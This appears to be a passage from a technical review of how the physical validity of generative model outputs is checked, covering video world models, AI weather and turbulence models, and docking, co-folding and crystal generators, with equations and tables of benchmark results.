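*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the prompt calls for it, even if the video model does not represent gravity. To distinguish following the prompt from predicting the physics, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) run every test in *TAILOR* with and without a description of the outcome. They chose 80 everyday tasks and paired each with its usual tool, two unusual tools that would work and two that could not. For example, a heavy book can be used to drive in a nail. A sponge cannot cut a carrot, so a correct video must show it failing.

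Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an AI judge, and human annotators answered the same checklist for each output. The table shows *interaction accuracy* for prompts that left the outcome open. This is the percentage of checklist items met about how the tool acts and the state that results. The first number in each pair comes from the AI judge and the second from the human annotators.

| Model | Usual tool | Unusual tool that works | Tool that cannot work |
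|---|---|---|---|
| Sora-2 (video) | 63 / 72 | 40 / 49 | 36 / 45 |
| Veo-3.1 (video) | 61 / 80 | 48 / 47 | 34 / 42 |
| Wan-2.2 (video) | 49 / 51 | 25 / 28 | 17 / 30 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 (video) | 45 / 47 | 23 / 34 | 22 / 20 |
| Nano-Banana-2 (still images) | 65 / 78 | 43 / 55 | 38 / 51 |

Google has not published the architecture of Nano-Banana-2, so it may not be a diffusion model. Describing the correct outcome hardly helped the video models, so failure to predict the outcome cannot be their only problem. With unsuitable tools, Sora-2's score rose from 36 to 37 when rated by the judge and from 45 to 47 when rated by people. But some of the fall across the table has little to do with physics. With unsuitable tools, the judge's score for Sora-2's scene setup, meaning whether the objects and their properties were correct, also fell from 66% to 39%.

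Robotics researchers use video generators as *world models*, which take a camera view and a series of robot movements and generate what the camera would see next. A developer can then test a control program without running the robot, but only if actions that would fail on the real robot also fail in the generated video. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such videos with recordings of real robots and human hands making the same movements. In its lead example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated one picks it up.

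The benchmark has 335 recorded episodes of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Duan and colleagues divide each episode into separate attempts, and an AI judge checks whether the end of each generated attempt matches facts about the real one, such as whether the gripper holds the cup. GE-Sim 2.0, the best of five models on the main robot, scored 97 out of 100 for placing the robot's arms correctly across three camera views over full two-minute episodes, but only 60 for the physical outcome. The next best model scored 42 for the outcome. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 73 for the outcome in the first 30 seconds, so the errors grew with time.

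About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated recordings failed, so a model that showed every attempt succeeding would still be right about 60% of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with the outcome score, which averages several facts per attempt, but it shows why an average is a poor measure of false successes. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) shows a robot world model generating failures when given faulty movements, but these are selected examples and do not show how often this happens.

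Other benchmarks use filmed scenes with no robot. *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) describes the original Physics-IQ as having 396 videos of 66 scenarios. The model is shown three seconds of each video and has to generate the next five. A newer version, Physics-IQ Verified, also has a track in which the model gets only the first frame and a caption. Each scene has two real recordings, and the difference between them indicates how much variation to expect from chance. *K2V* (2026) lists scores of 34.8 for Grok Imagine Video, 33.4 for Hunyuan Video 1.5 and 25.3 for P-Video, on a scale where 100 means matching reality as closely as a second recording does. These are not the highest scores it lists. Physics-IQ and the robot benchmark both measure accuracy, so a video loses points if it shows a different but physically possible outcome.

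A program can test physical validity alone by checking relations between measurements within the generated video. If a ball falls from rest with constant acceleration, its total drop at equal time intervals might be 0, 1, 4 and 9 units, so the distances covered in each interval are 1, 3 and 5, increasing by 2 each time. Drops of 0, 1, 4 and 8 would give distances of 1, 3 and 4, which means the acceleration changed. This test works without knowing the scale of the scene, provided the camera views the fall from the side and air resistance is negligible. It cannot detect gravity that is constant but too weak, which looks the same as slow motion. *Principia* (2026) scores more than 4,000 generated videos on such relations and concludes that current generators do not reliably preserve them. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) takes measurements in 40 controlled tasks and finds that eight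 models did worse on physics than on keeping the video coherent over time.

### AI judges and human ratings

Measuring physical errors is laborious, so many benchmarks use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images or video, to judge whether a clip looks physically right. In *Principia*'s tests, the best such model distinguished physically consistent videos from ones with violations 67% of the time, and most models were close to chance. *PhysWeep* likewise found that an AI plausibility rating did not track measured physical coherence. In *RoboWorld* (2026), GPT-4o scored three robot videos 5, 5 and 4 out of 5, although almost nothing had changed in them.

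Developers try to prevent such mistakes with detailed instructions. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) tells its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, not to credit a robot with success if the object teleports to its goal, vanishes and reappears, or moves on its own. Narrow questions probably help more. Duan and colleagues ask their judge yes-or-no questions about a visible end state, and the preferences implied by the scores matched human preferences in 88% to 93% of paired comparisons. They also report that the judge accepted every criterion when shown the real recordings, so it did not reject correct frames in that test. The test does not measure how often the judge accepts incorrect ones.

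Li and colleagues describe their AI and human scores as strongly consistent, but the two agree much better on which models are clearly weak than on how to rank models of similar quality. With usual tools, the AI judge scored Sora-2 slightly above Veo-3.1, while people scored Veo-3.1 eight points above Sora-2. With unusual tools that work, the AI judge ranked Veo-3.1 higher and people ranked Sora-2 higher.

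Agreement with human judgments is a limited standard because people also miss physical errors. Kang and colleagues show simulated scenes in which a ball and a gap differ in size by about a pixel, so a video that gets the outcome wrong still looks plausible. Measuring objects' positions can catch errors that a viewer would miss, but only if the video is clear enough to track them. *Principia* limits its claims to videos that are otherwise interpretable. Scores from such tests cover only the clips that could be measured, so they may leave out the worst failures.

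*PhysQ2QBench* (2026) has 594 test inputs covering 23 tasks. It combines questions about events and visible behaviour at the lower levels with numerical targets from physical laws at the higher ones.

### Physical information inside the network

A network that generates physically wrong videos may still contain the relevant physical information. Researchers can test for it with a *linear probe*. They record the network's internal activations h while it processes videos and fit a simple formula, w·h + b, to predict a quantity such as speed. If the formula works on new videos, the activations contain that quantity in an easily readable form.

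Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran the samplers of three video diffusion models backwards, from existing test videos to noise, and recorded the networks' activations. They then trained linear probes on these activations to tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that disappears. Probes on the best model, WAN-1.3B, were right about 81% of the time. Probes on the compressed codes that the network receives as input were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, so the readable signal arose inside the denoising network. The result depends on following the sampling path closely. With 20 backward steps instead of 100, the video could still be reconstructed with only mild quality loss, but probe accuracy on WAN-1.3B fell from 82% to 57%.

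Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, used simulated videos with known values to find information about speed, direction, momentum and gravity in the activations of three larger models. To test whether the models use this information, they took generated videos of a ball rolling left, pushed the activations towards what their probe associated with rolling right, and generated the videos again from the same noise. In all three models, some of the balls then rolled right, and this happened more often than when a text prompt specified that direction. Pushing the activations towards "left" made none of the balls change direction. For direction at least, the information that the probe detects influences the output.

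*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), however, reports weak results from linear probes on one physics benchmark, both for LTX-Video and for models that are not diffusion models. More complex probes did much better, but a complex probe can compute part of the answer itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the network. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) cautions that even a successful linear probe shows only that information can be decoded, not that the model uses it. Esmati and colleagues found that the layers where plausibility was easiest to decode were not the ones where added noise did the most damage.

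These findings are compatible with frequent violations. Kneifl and colleagues note that their probes read physical states but do not test whether the law connecting those states holds. For example, a probe could perfectly read activations that encode a ball speeding up from 2 to 3 metres per second between frames with no force acting on it. Even an R² of 0.99 for speed leaves a typical error of a tenth of the spread in speeds. If speeds vary by about 1 metre per second, that error is 0.1 metres per second, enough to put a ball half a metre out of place after five seconds. Some of the error may come from the probe rather than the network.

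Recognising a violation is also a different task from avoiding one. The probes mostly read activations from finished videos supplied by the researchers, whereas a generator must build a consistent video from noise, and its training loss does not specifically reward consistency. A small ball that disappears changes few pixels and may add little to the loss. Probes could still be useful during sampling. Kneifl and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues that uses them to discard implausible candidate videos before they are finished.

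## Broken balances and conservation laws in weather and fluid models

Unlike video generators, weather and fluid models directly generate velocity, temperature and pressure at every point of a grid. A program can put these numbers straight into an equation and calculate the residual. Some of these equations are conservation laws, which hold exactly, while others are balances, which the real atmosphere obeys only approximately.

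### Exact conservation laws

Under mass conservation, the density ρ at a point can change only if mass flows in or out:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρ**u**) = 0

Here **u** = (u, v, w) is the velocity. If the density is constant, as it nearly is in water, the equation reduces to *incompressibility*:

∇·**u** = ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y + ∂w/∂z = 0

The sum is the *divergence*, the net outflow from a small volume. If u rises by 0.3 metres per second across a one-metre cell and v falls by 0.1, w must fall by 0.2, because any other change would create or destroy fluid inside the cell.

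A flow in a periodic box is a sum of waves, and it is incompressible when the velocity in each wave is perpendicular to the direction in which the wave varies. This rules out one of the three velocity directions for each wave. Random noise has no preferred direction, so on average a third of its energy is in the direction ruled out, or half in a two-dimensional flow.

For the whole atmosphere, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, calculate the total mass of dry air from the surface pressure p_s, which is very nearly the weight of the air above each square metre:

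M_d = Σ A (p_s/g − W)

The sum runs over all grid cells, A is a cell's area, g is the acceleration due to gravity and W is the mass of water vapour above each square metre. M_d should stay constant throughout a forecast. The mass of water vapour can change through evaporation and rain, so its trend is compared with the trend in ERA5. ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and most AI weather models are trained on it.

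### Approximate balances

*Hydrostatic balance* holds when the pressure difference between the bottom and top of a layer of air supports the layer's weight. For a thin layer, dp/dz = −ρg, where p is pressure and z is height. The gas law gives the density as ρ = p/(R_d T_v), where R_d = 287.05 J/(kg K) is the gas constant of dry air. The virtual temperature T_v is the ordinary temperature with a small correction for humidity. Substituting the density and adding up the thin layers between pressures p₁ and p₂ gives the thickness:

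Δz = (R_d T̄_v / g) ln(p₁/p₂)

where T̄_v is the layer's mean virtual temperature. Between 1000 and 500 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the lower half of the atmosphere by mass, a mean of 273 K gives 287.05 × 273 / 9.80665 × ln 2, or about 5,540 metres. Each kelvin of error changes this by about 20 metres. If a generated state has that temperature but puts the two pressure levels 5,600 metres apart, its temperatures and heights disagree by about 3 K.

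*Geostrophic balance* relates wind to pressure. In large-scale flow away from the equator, the Coriolis force due to the Earth's rotation nearly cancels the force from the pressure gradient. The wind therefore blows along lines of equal pressure, with components

u_g = −(1/f) ∂Φ/∂y and v_g = (1/f) ∂Φ/∂x

where x points east, y points north, Φ is g times the height of a pressure surface, and f = 2Ω sin(latitude), with Ω the Earth's rotation rate. Suppose the 500 hPa surface drops by 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres towards the north, at 45° N. The geostrophic wind is then about 9.5 metres per second from the west. A generated wind of 15 metres per second would be out of balance by 5.5.

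### Why zero residual is the wrong target

*Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) explains that real winds depart from geostrophic balance when the flow curves, when the air gains or loses heat, and when the wind speeds up or slows down. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, add that imbalances drive the atmosphere's evolution and are largest in severe storms. A model that forced every departure from balance to zero would therefore remove some real atmospheric behavior.

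Kasteleyn and colleagues instead measure the *excess imbalance*, which is the root-mean-square residual of the forecast minus that of ERA5. A positive value means the forecast has too much imbalance, and a negative value means it has too little.

Most of the hydrostatic residual in ERA5, the reference, comes from interpolating between levels and merging in observations, not from real vertical motion, so a model with zero excess residual reproduces those errors too. Resolution also affects the comparison with ERA5. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) found that three AI models, none of them a diffusion model, differed from ERA5 in their degree of geostrophic balance, but most of the difference disappeared once ERA5 was as smooth as the forecasts.

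A single average also doesn't show where the imbalance is. Suppose storms give the reference an imbalance of 3 metres per second. A model that blurred the storms, reducing their imbalance to 2, and added unrelated noise of 2.2 would have a total imbalance of √(2² + 2.2²), or about 3, so its excess over the reference would be almost zero. Pasquini and colleagues therefore also check whether the imbalances occur where the storm's structure would produce them.

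### Generated turbulence

Li, Buzzicotti and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Diffusion Model for Synthesis of 3D Turbulent Data*, tested diffusion models on simulated turbulence in a rotating box, a flow with two exact constraints. The velocity field has zero divergence everywhere, and its average over the box is zero, so the fluid has no net momentum. The training set had 600 snapshots on a 64 × 64 × 64 grid, taken far enough apart in time to be nearly independent.

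One diffusion model was standard, and a second started with thin slabs of the flow and worked up to the full box. Both violated the two constraints. The generated fields had a wider spread of divergence values than the simulated ones, and their mean momentum was not zero.

The statistics of the flow were wrong as well. The standard model's energy spectrum, which shows how much energy the flow has at each scale, deviated clearly from the simulation's. Training on slabs first reduced the deviation but did not remove it. Li and colleagues also measured *intermittency*, the tendency of turbulence to concentrate violent motion in a few places. They took the differences δu between velocities a fixed distance apart and calculated the flatness:

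K = ⟨δu⁴⟩ / ⟨δu²⟩²

The flatness K is 3 for a bell curve and 10 if one difference in ten is +1 or −1 and the rest are zero. The standard model's flatness was too low at small distances, and the model generated too few extreme values of vorticity, the local rate of rotation. The model trained on slabs got the vorticity about right, but its flatness was wrong at every distance for the part of the flow that varies along the rotation axis.

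The violations must come from errors in the learned network or the sampler. Both constraints are linear, so the Jensen gap is zero and averaging cannot explain why they were broken. A version with the two constraints built in, trained on the same 600 snapshots, closely matched the simulation's spectrum and flatness, so a shortage of data does not fully explain the wrong statistics.

Even the simulated fields show a little divergence, because the check approximates derivatives more crudely than the simulation did. Li and colleagues therefore compare the distribution of divergence in the generated fields with that in the simulated fields, rather than with zero.

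A method's success on simpler flows is weak evidence that it will work on turbulence of this kind. Biferale and Buzzicotti, who also worked on the rotating-box study, warn in *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) that researchers often test new methods on smooth two-dimensional flows or the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. These lack the rough, intermittent small scales of three-dimensional turbulence.

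### Weather models without diffusion

*PhysMetrics.Weather* has the most detailed conservation scores for AI weather models. None of the five systems it evaluates is a diffusion model, but the scores provide a baseline for judging diffusion models. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi are neural networks trained to minimise the average error of a single forecast. NeuralGCM combines a neural network with a conventional physics solver, and IFS HRES is the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GenCast, Google DeepMind's diffusion model, appears only in the plans for future work.

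Kasteleyn and colleagues used one forecast for each day of 2020. The table shows the drifts over ten days and the balances at day ten. FuXi has no drift figures because its archived forecasts lack humidity.

| Model | Dry air drift (% per day) | Water drift relative to ERA5 (% per day) | Excess geostrophic imbalance (m/s) | Excess hydrostatic imbalance (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS HRES | +0.0003 | −0.10 | +0.17 | −1.7 |
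| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.02 | −0.50 | −11.9 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.27 | +1.76 | −12.3 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.18 | +2.08 | −19.5 |
| FuXi | – | – | +28.79 | −33.6 |

GraphCast's seemingly small loss of dry air over ten days is equivalent to a fall of about 0.3 hPa in surface pressure everywhere on Earth. Its atmosphere also gains almost 2% more water than ERA5's over the same period, while Pangu-Weather's dries out. NeuralGCM's near-perfect dry-air figure is weak evidence of how well the model conserves dry air, because the archive had no surface pressure for it and Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's.

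The hydrostatic check uses the layer between 850 and 500 hPa, where an error of 1 K changes the thickness term by about 152 m²/s². GraphCast's −19.5 therefore corresponds to only 0.13 K. The negative sign means that the forecasts are closer to perfect balance than ERA5, which Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute to smoothing. A network that minimises squared error predicts an average of the possible futures. The hydrostatic residual is almost linear, so if two equally likely futures have residuals of +20 and −20, their average has a residual of about zero. The same cancellation should lower the geostrophic imbalance, but the imbalance rose in all three pure neural networks, so other errors must outweigh the cancellation there.

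### Diffusion weather models

A diffusion model generates individual possible futures instead of their average, so it need not smooth the forecast. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reported that its model was more skilful than ECMWF's ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts started from slightly different conditions.

GenCast has a different problem at small scales. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* describes a study led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon that compared a year of GenCast forecasts from 2021 with ECMWF's physics-based models, using the wind at 300 hPa, near the height of the jet stream. At the scale of highs, lows and typhoons, the spread of GenCast's forecasts grew realistically. Below about 400 kilometres, GenCast's energy rose during the forecast while the physics-based models lost energy, and GenCast's energy spectrum flattened into a plateau like that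 of random noise.

The researchers then split the wind into a rotating part and a diverging part. In the real atmosphere these have different strengths at certain scales, but in GenCast they became equal at small scales. Two-dimensional noise also has equal energy in each part, and Kim suspects that the noise used to generate the forecasts remains in them. But the team also found the flat spectrum in AIFS-ENS, an ECMWF ensemble model that injects noise into its network but is trained on a forecast score instead of by denoising. The cause may be common to several kinds of noise-driven model.

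In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) directly compare NVIDIA's Atlas, a diffusion model, with nine AI models of other types. They ran each model from 30 starting dates and scored the forecasts on four balances: geostrophic, hydrostatic, the relation between temperature and the change of wind with height, and the weakness of horizontal divergence relative to rotation. The composite score is 1 for perfect balance, but ERA5 scores only about 0.55, so a model's distance from 0.55 is more informative than its score.

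| Forecast at day 15 | Diffusion model | Composite score | Difference from ERA5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | no | 0.63 | +0.08 |
| FengWu | no | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Atlas | yes | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| FuXi | no | 0.34 | −0.21 |

Atlas is further out of balance than two of these models and closer to balance than the third. The scores therefore do not separate diffusion models from the rest, but the energy spectra do. By day five, the seven models trained on squared error had less than half of ERA5's energy at wavelengths of about 500 kilometres, and by day 15 this loss had spread to wavelengths of about 1,300 kilometres. Atlas instead had too much small-scale energy, as GenCast does.

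Garg and colleagues explain Atlas's result by saying it gets the energy of each field right but loses the relations between fields. They attribute this partly to the model sampling each field's own distribution. But the diffusion loss covers all the fields together, so a more likely cause is that errors in the learned score build up over a long forecast.

Some diffusion models do better on simpler checks. *Appa* (2025) reports that its latent diffusion model kept temperature, pressure and height consistent almost as well as ERA5 does, and that its winds mostly blew at right angles to the pressure gradient. But geostrophic balance also determines wind speed, and checking the angle alone would miss a wind twice as strong as it should be.

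The starting noise may also matter. Hou and Wang's (2026) *VistaCast*, a flow-matching model that forecasts 44 days ahead, starts from noise with the same correlations between variables as typical forecast errors, and their tests indicate that this preserves physical consistency better. There is still little independent evidence on diffusion models, partly because they are hard to run. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) left out GenCast because its errors grew faster in the researchers' own setup than in published results.

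### Whether good forecast scores imply good physics

The usual forecast scores do not test relations between variables or between neighbouring points. Researchers often score ensemble forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards forecasts that are close to the truth and have the right spread. Hou and Wang, for example, calculate it separately for each variable at each grid point. Shuffling the values among 50 forecasts, separately at every grid point, would leave the CRPS unchanged, but each forecast would become a patchwork of 50 different weather patterns, with meaningless pressure gradients and winds unrelated to them.

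A less realistic forecast can have a lower squared error. If a forecast contains a wave of the correct amplitude A but shifted by an angle θ, its mean squared error is A²(1 − cos θ). A forecast that leaves the wave out has an error of A²/2, which is lower when the shift exceeds 60 degrees, or a sixth of a wavelength. For a weather feature with a wavelength of 600 kilometres, that is a position error of 100 kilometres.

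FuXi is the clearest practical example of a model that forecasts well but loses physical balance. Garg and colleagues rank it among the top three models for 500 hPa height at most forecast lengths, but its balance score fell from 0.61 on day one to 0.34 on day 15, the steepest decline of all ten models. Kasteleyn and colleagues also found that FuXi had by far the largest geostrophic imbalance. GenCast also has good forecast scores, but its small-scale features resemble noise.

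Pasquini and colleagues found the same mismatch in Bris, a regional model that does not use diffusion, during Storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands in July 2023. Its average errors were relatively low, but noise at fine scales produced unrealistic gradients and disrupted several balances. This is only one storm, but it shows that models that don't sample randomly can also produce this kind of noise.

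Kasteleyn and colleagues also tested the link between forecast error and imbalance statistically, using Pangu-Weather's daily forecasts. Errors in the height of the 500 hPa surface explained at most 5% of the variation in geostrophic imbalance (R² = 0.048) and 2% of that in hydrostatic imbalance, so the model's worst forecasts are not reliably its least balanced ones. Determining whether models with better forecast scores tend to have better physics would require a comparison across many models.

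## Invalid geometry in generated molecules and crystals

Models that predict molecular structures can score well on accuracy while breaking physical rules, as FuXi does with the weather. They output atom positions, so the checks concern distances, angles and shapes. These checks work well for molecules because a molecule's bonds fix most of its geometry. For crystals, the main question is whether the atoms would stay in the proposed arrangement, which depends on energy and is much harder to answer.

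### Checks on molecular geometry

A *ligand* is a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to a protein. Docking programs predict its *pose*, the position and shape it takes when bound. *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) introduced a program that checks whether a pose is physically plausible. The table lists its main checks. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

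| Check | A pose passes if |
|---|---|
| Bond lengths and angles | each is between 75% of the lower and 125% of the upper limit expected from the molecule's bonds |
| Flat rings | every atom in an aromatic ring is within 0.25 Å of a shared plane |
| Chirality | the molecule has the same handedness as the one requested |
| Clashes with the protein | every pair of atoms is further apart than 75% of their summed van der Waals radii |
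| Overlap with the protein | less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume is inside the protein |
| Energy | it is at most 100 times the average for 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule |

An atom's van der Waals radius is roughly half the distance between two atoms of its element that touch but are not bonded. For carbon it is about 1.7 Å. Two unbonded carbon atoms clash if they are closer than 2.55 Å, which is 75% of the sum of their radii.

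Buttenschoen and colleagues set the limits loosely enough that almost every experimental structure in their test sets passes, because experimental structures have flaws too. In an earlier survey they cite, 81 of 305 high-quality experimental complexes contained clashes. Other researchers had proposed a maximum energy ratio of 7, which about 5% of experimental ligands exceed. The checks catch only badly wrong poses and may miss strained ones.

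Chirality needs its own check. A carbon atom bonded to four different groups can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and the two forms of a drug can have different effects in the body. All the bond lengths and angles are the same in both. Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, tell them apart with a signed volume:

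V = (r₁ − r₀) · [(r₂ − r₀) × (r₃ − r₀)]

Here r₀ is the position of the central atom, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are those of three neighbours in a fixed order. If the centre is at the origin and the neighbours are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), V is 1. Moving the first neighbour to (−1, 0, 0) gives the mirror image, with V = −1. The average of the two forms has V = 0 and puts that neighbour on top of the central atom. A denoised estimate that averages the two forms is therefore invalid, as with the points on the circle.

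### Well-placed but invalid poses

Researchers usually measure docking accuracy by the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between the predicted and experimental atom positions. They typically count a pose as correct if its RMSD is at most 2 Å, which is longer than a carbon–carbon bond. If one atom in a 25-atom ligand is 1 Å out of place and the rest are perfect, the RMSD is only √(1/25), or 0.2 Å, although the error is large enough to ruin that atom's bonds.

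Buttenschoen and colleagues tested five neural networks, of which only DiffDock is a diffusion model, and two conventional docking programs, Gold and AutoDock Vina. The table gives results for five of these seven methods on 85 well-known complexes. Around half of these complexes were in the database that supplied the networks' training data.

| Program | Type | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and valid |
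|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | diffusion model | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | conventional | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | other neural network | 59% | 6% |
| AutoDock Vina | conventional | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | other neural network | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock ranked first on position alone, but about a third of its well-placed poses were invalid. Among the other networks, Uni-Mol often got bond lengths wrong, TankBind often got the handedness wrong, and EquiBind tended to put the ligand too close to the protein. On 308 newer complexes that none of the networks had trained on, DiffDock produced an accurate and valid pose for 12%, and AutoDock Vina did so for 58%.

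AI methods have since overtaken the conventional programs. *PoseX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods on 718 complexes published from 2022 onwards. SurfDock, a diffusion model, had the highest success rate, at 78%, compared with 48% for the physics-based program Glide. Both received the location of the binding site. AlphaFold 3, which had to find the site itself, reached about 60%. Relaxing the poses to a lower energy removed most clashes, but most of the models that predict the protein and ligand together still had problems with the ligand's handedness.

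### Failure rates of co-folding models

*Co-folding* models predict the shape of a whole complex of proteins, nucleic acids and ligands at once. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 is the best known, and Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3 are open models of similar design. All three are diffusion models that directly generate the coordinates of every atom. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues explain that the training loss of AlphaFold 3 and related models does not penalise invalid geometry, except through a term for certain bonds.

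They had each model make five attempts at each target complex and counted a target as a failure only if all five were invalid. AlphaFold 3 failed on 26% of 66 targets from CASP15, a 2022 structure prediction contest. For Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3, they also counted errors by type in the best of the five attempts. "Chains" in the table are the separate molecules in a complex, including ligands.

| Test set (targets) | Model | Targets with no valid attempt | Clashing pairs of chains | Wrong handedness | Bad bond lengths or angles | Clashes within a ligand |
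|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP15 (66) | Boltz-2 | 30% | 40 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| | OpenFold-3 | 18% | 18 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CASP16 (52) | Boltz-2 | 46% | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | OpenFold-3 | 31% | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoseBusters, single protein (134) | Boltz-2 | 5% | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | OpenFold-3 | 14% | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| PoseBusters, complexes (164) | Boltz-2 | 50% | 139 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| | OpenFold-3 | 41% | 65 | 56 | 0 | 4 |
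| Boltz test set (541) | Boltz-2 | 39% | 576 | 0 | 76 | 10 |
| | OpenFold-3 | 32% | 494 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neither model produced a bent aromatic ring or a twisted double bond in any of these structures. Clashes between chains were by far the most common error, perhaps because a large complex has so many pairs of atoms that could clash. If 1,000 pairs of atoms face each other where two chains meet, and each pair has an independent 0.1% chance of being too close, 63% of samples will contain at least one clash.

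The number of clashes also depends on how close two atoms must be to count as clashing. In 20 Boltz-2 structures for four CASP16 targets, 2,309 pairs of atoms from different chains were closer than 85% of the sum of their radii, but only 1,037 were under the official limit of 75%. All 20 structures had at least one clash under that stricter limit.

The models don't remove these clashes by themselves. On four targets with many clashes, the total overlap in Boltz-2's denoised estimates rose by 12% over the last 40 of 200 sampling steps. The overall structure had settled before these steps, and small corrections during them made every structure in the table valid without loss of accuracy. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues therefore attribute most failures to small local errors rather than a wrong overall arrangement. Their checks do not cover the protein backbone, the positions of hydrogen atoms or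 the strain from twisted bonds, so a structure can pass them without being fully realistic.

The models can also rank differently on validity and accuracy. Boltz-2 produced a valid structure for 95% of the single-protein targets, and OpenFold-3 for 86%. But OpenFold-3 placed 82% of the ligands within 2 Å of the right position, and Boltz-2 placed 69%. Both accuracy figures use the best of five attempts.

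### Physics or memory

A model can also place a ligand in a pocket that would repel it, and a geometry check would not detect this error if no atoms overlap. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four co-folding models (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) for this error by altering binding sites. Their main example was the protein CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged parts of the protein help hold it in place.

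Masters and colleagues changed the 11 amino acids that touch ATP in three ways. In one version, they replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that hold ATP. In another, they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket. In the third, they replaced each amino acid with one very different in size and polarity.

With glycine, all four models kept ATP in essentially the same pose. With phenylalanine, some models moved ATP, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions contained overlapping atoms. With the dissimilar amino acids, the models still put ATP in its original site, and several predictions again had severe clashes.

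Masters and colleagues ran physics-based simulations of the altered proteins to check whether ATP should still bind. In the unaltered protein, ATP was bound with probability 0.61. With glycine the probability fell only to 0.42, so leaving ATP in the pocket was not a clear mistake. In the other two versions it was 0.00, which makes those predictions much stronger evidence against the models.

The simulations also change the interpretation of one of the tests on altered ligands. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and weakens its binding to the protein. Chai-1 moved the ligand out of the pocket after the first addition, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response. But in the simulation, glucose with one methyl group was still bound with probability 0.81, so the three models that barely moved it were closer to the simulation.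 The probability fell to 0.06 after the second addition, but Boltz-1 kept the ligand near its original site even with all the methyl groups added.

Memorization of specific training examples does not fully explain these results. The complex of CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but three of the four models also kept a ligand in place in altered versions of MEK1, whose complex with that ligand was not. Masters and colleagues then altered the binding sites of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands that it had placed correctly in the original sites stayed in the same pose. AlphaFold 3's sensitivity to the changes did not correlate with the number of related training examples.

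A likely reason is that the models' inputs hardly changed. Co-folding models look up related proteins and known structures in databases, and a search with 11 altered amino acids probably returns the same matches as before. The models also must place the ligand somewhere, and their training structures mostly show ligands that bind. The results therefore show that the models rely on resemblance to known proteins, much as the video models of Kang and colleagues relied on resemblance to familiar objects. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) likewise found that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a complex is to the training data.

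### Checks on crystals

A crystal repeats one small box of atoms, the *unit cell*, in every direction. Diffusion models for crystals generate the cell's shape and the types and positions of its atoms. *LEMAT-GENBENCH* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard set of tests for the generated crystals.

The minimum-distance check requires all atoms to be more than 0.7 Å apart, including atoms in neighbouring copies of the cell. Two atoms at 5% and 95% of the way along a 4 Å edge are 3.6 Å apart within the cell, but each is only 0.4 Å from the nearest copy of the other. The limit excludes only extreme overlaps. Two iron atoms 1 Å apart would pass, although neighbouring atoms in solid iron are about 2.5 Å apart. Betala and colleagues also require plausible densities and cell dimensions.

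In many compounds, atoms carry electric charges that must cancel out. Sodium chloride passes the *charge neutrality* check because sodium is +1 and chlorine is −1. A crystal with two sodium atoms per chlorine atom would fail because it would have a surplus charge of +1 for each chlorine atom.

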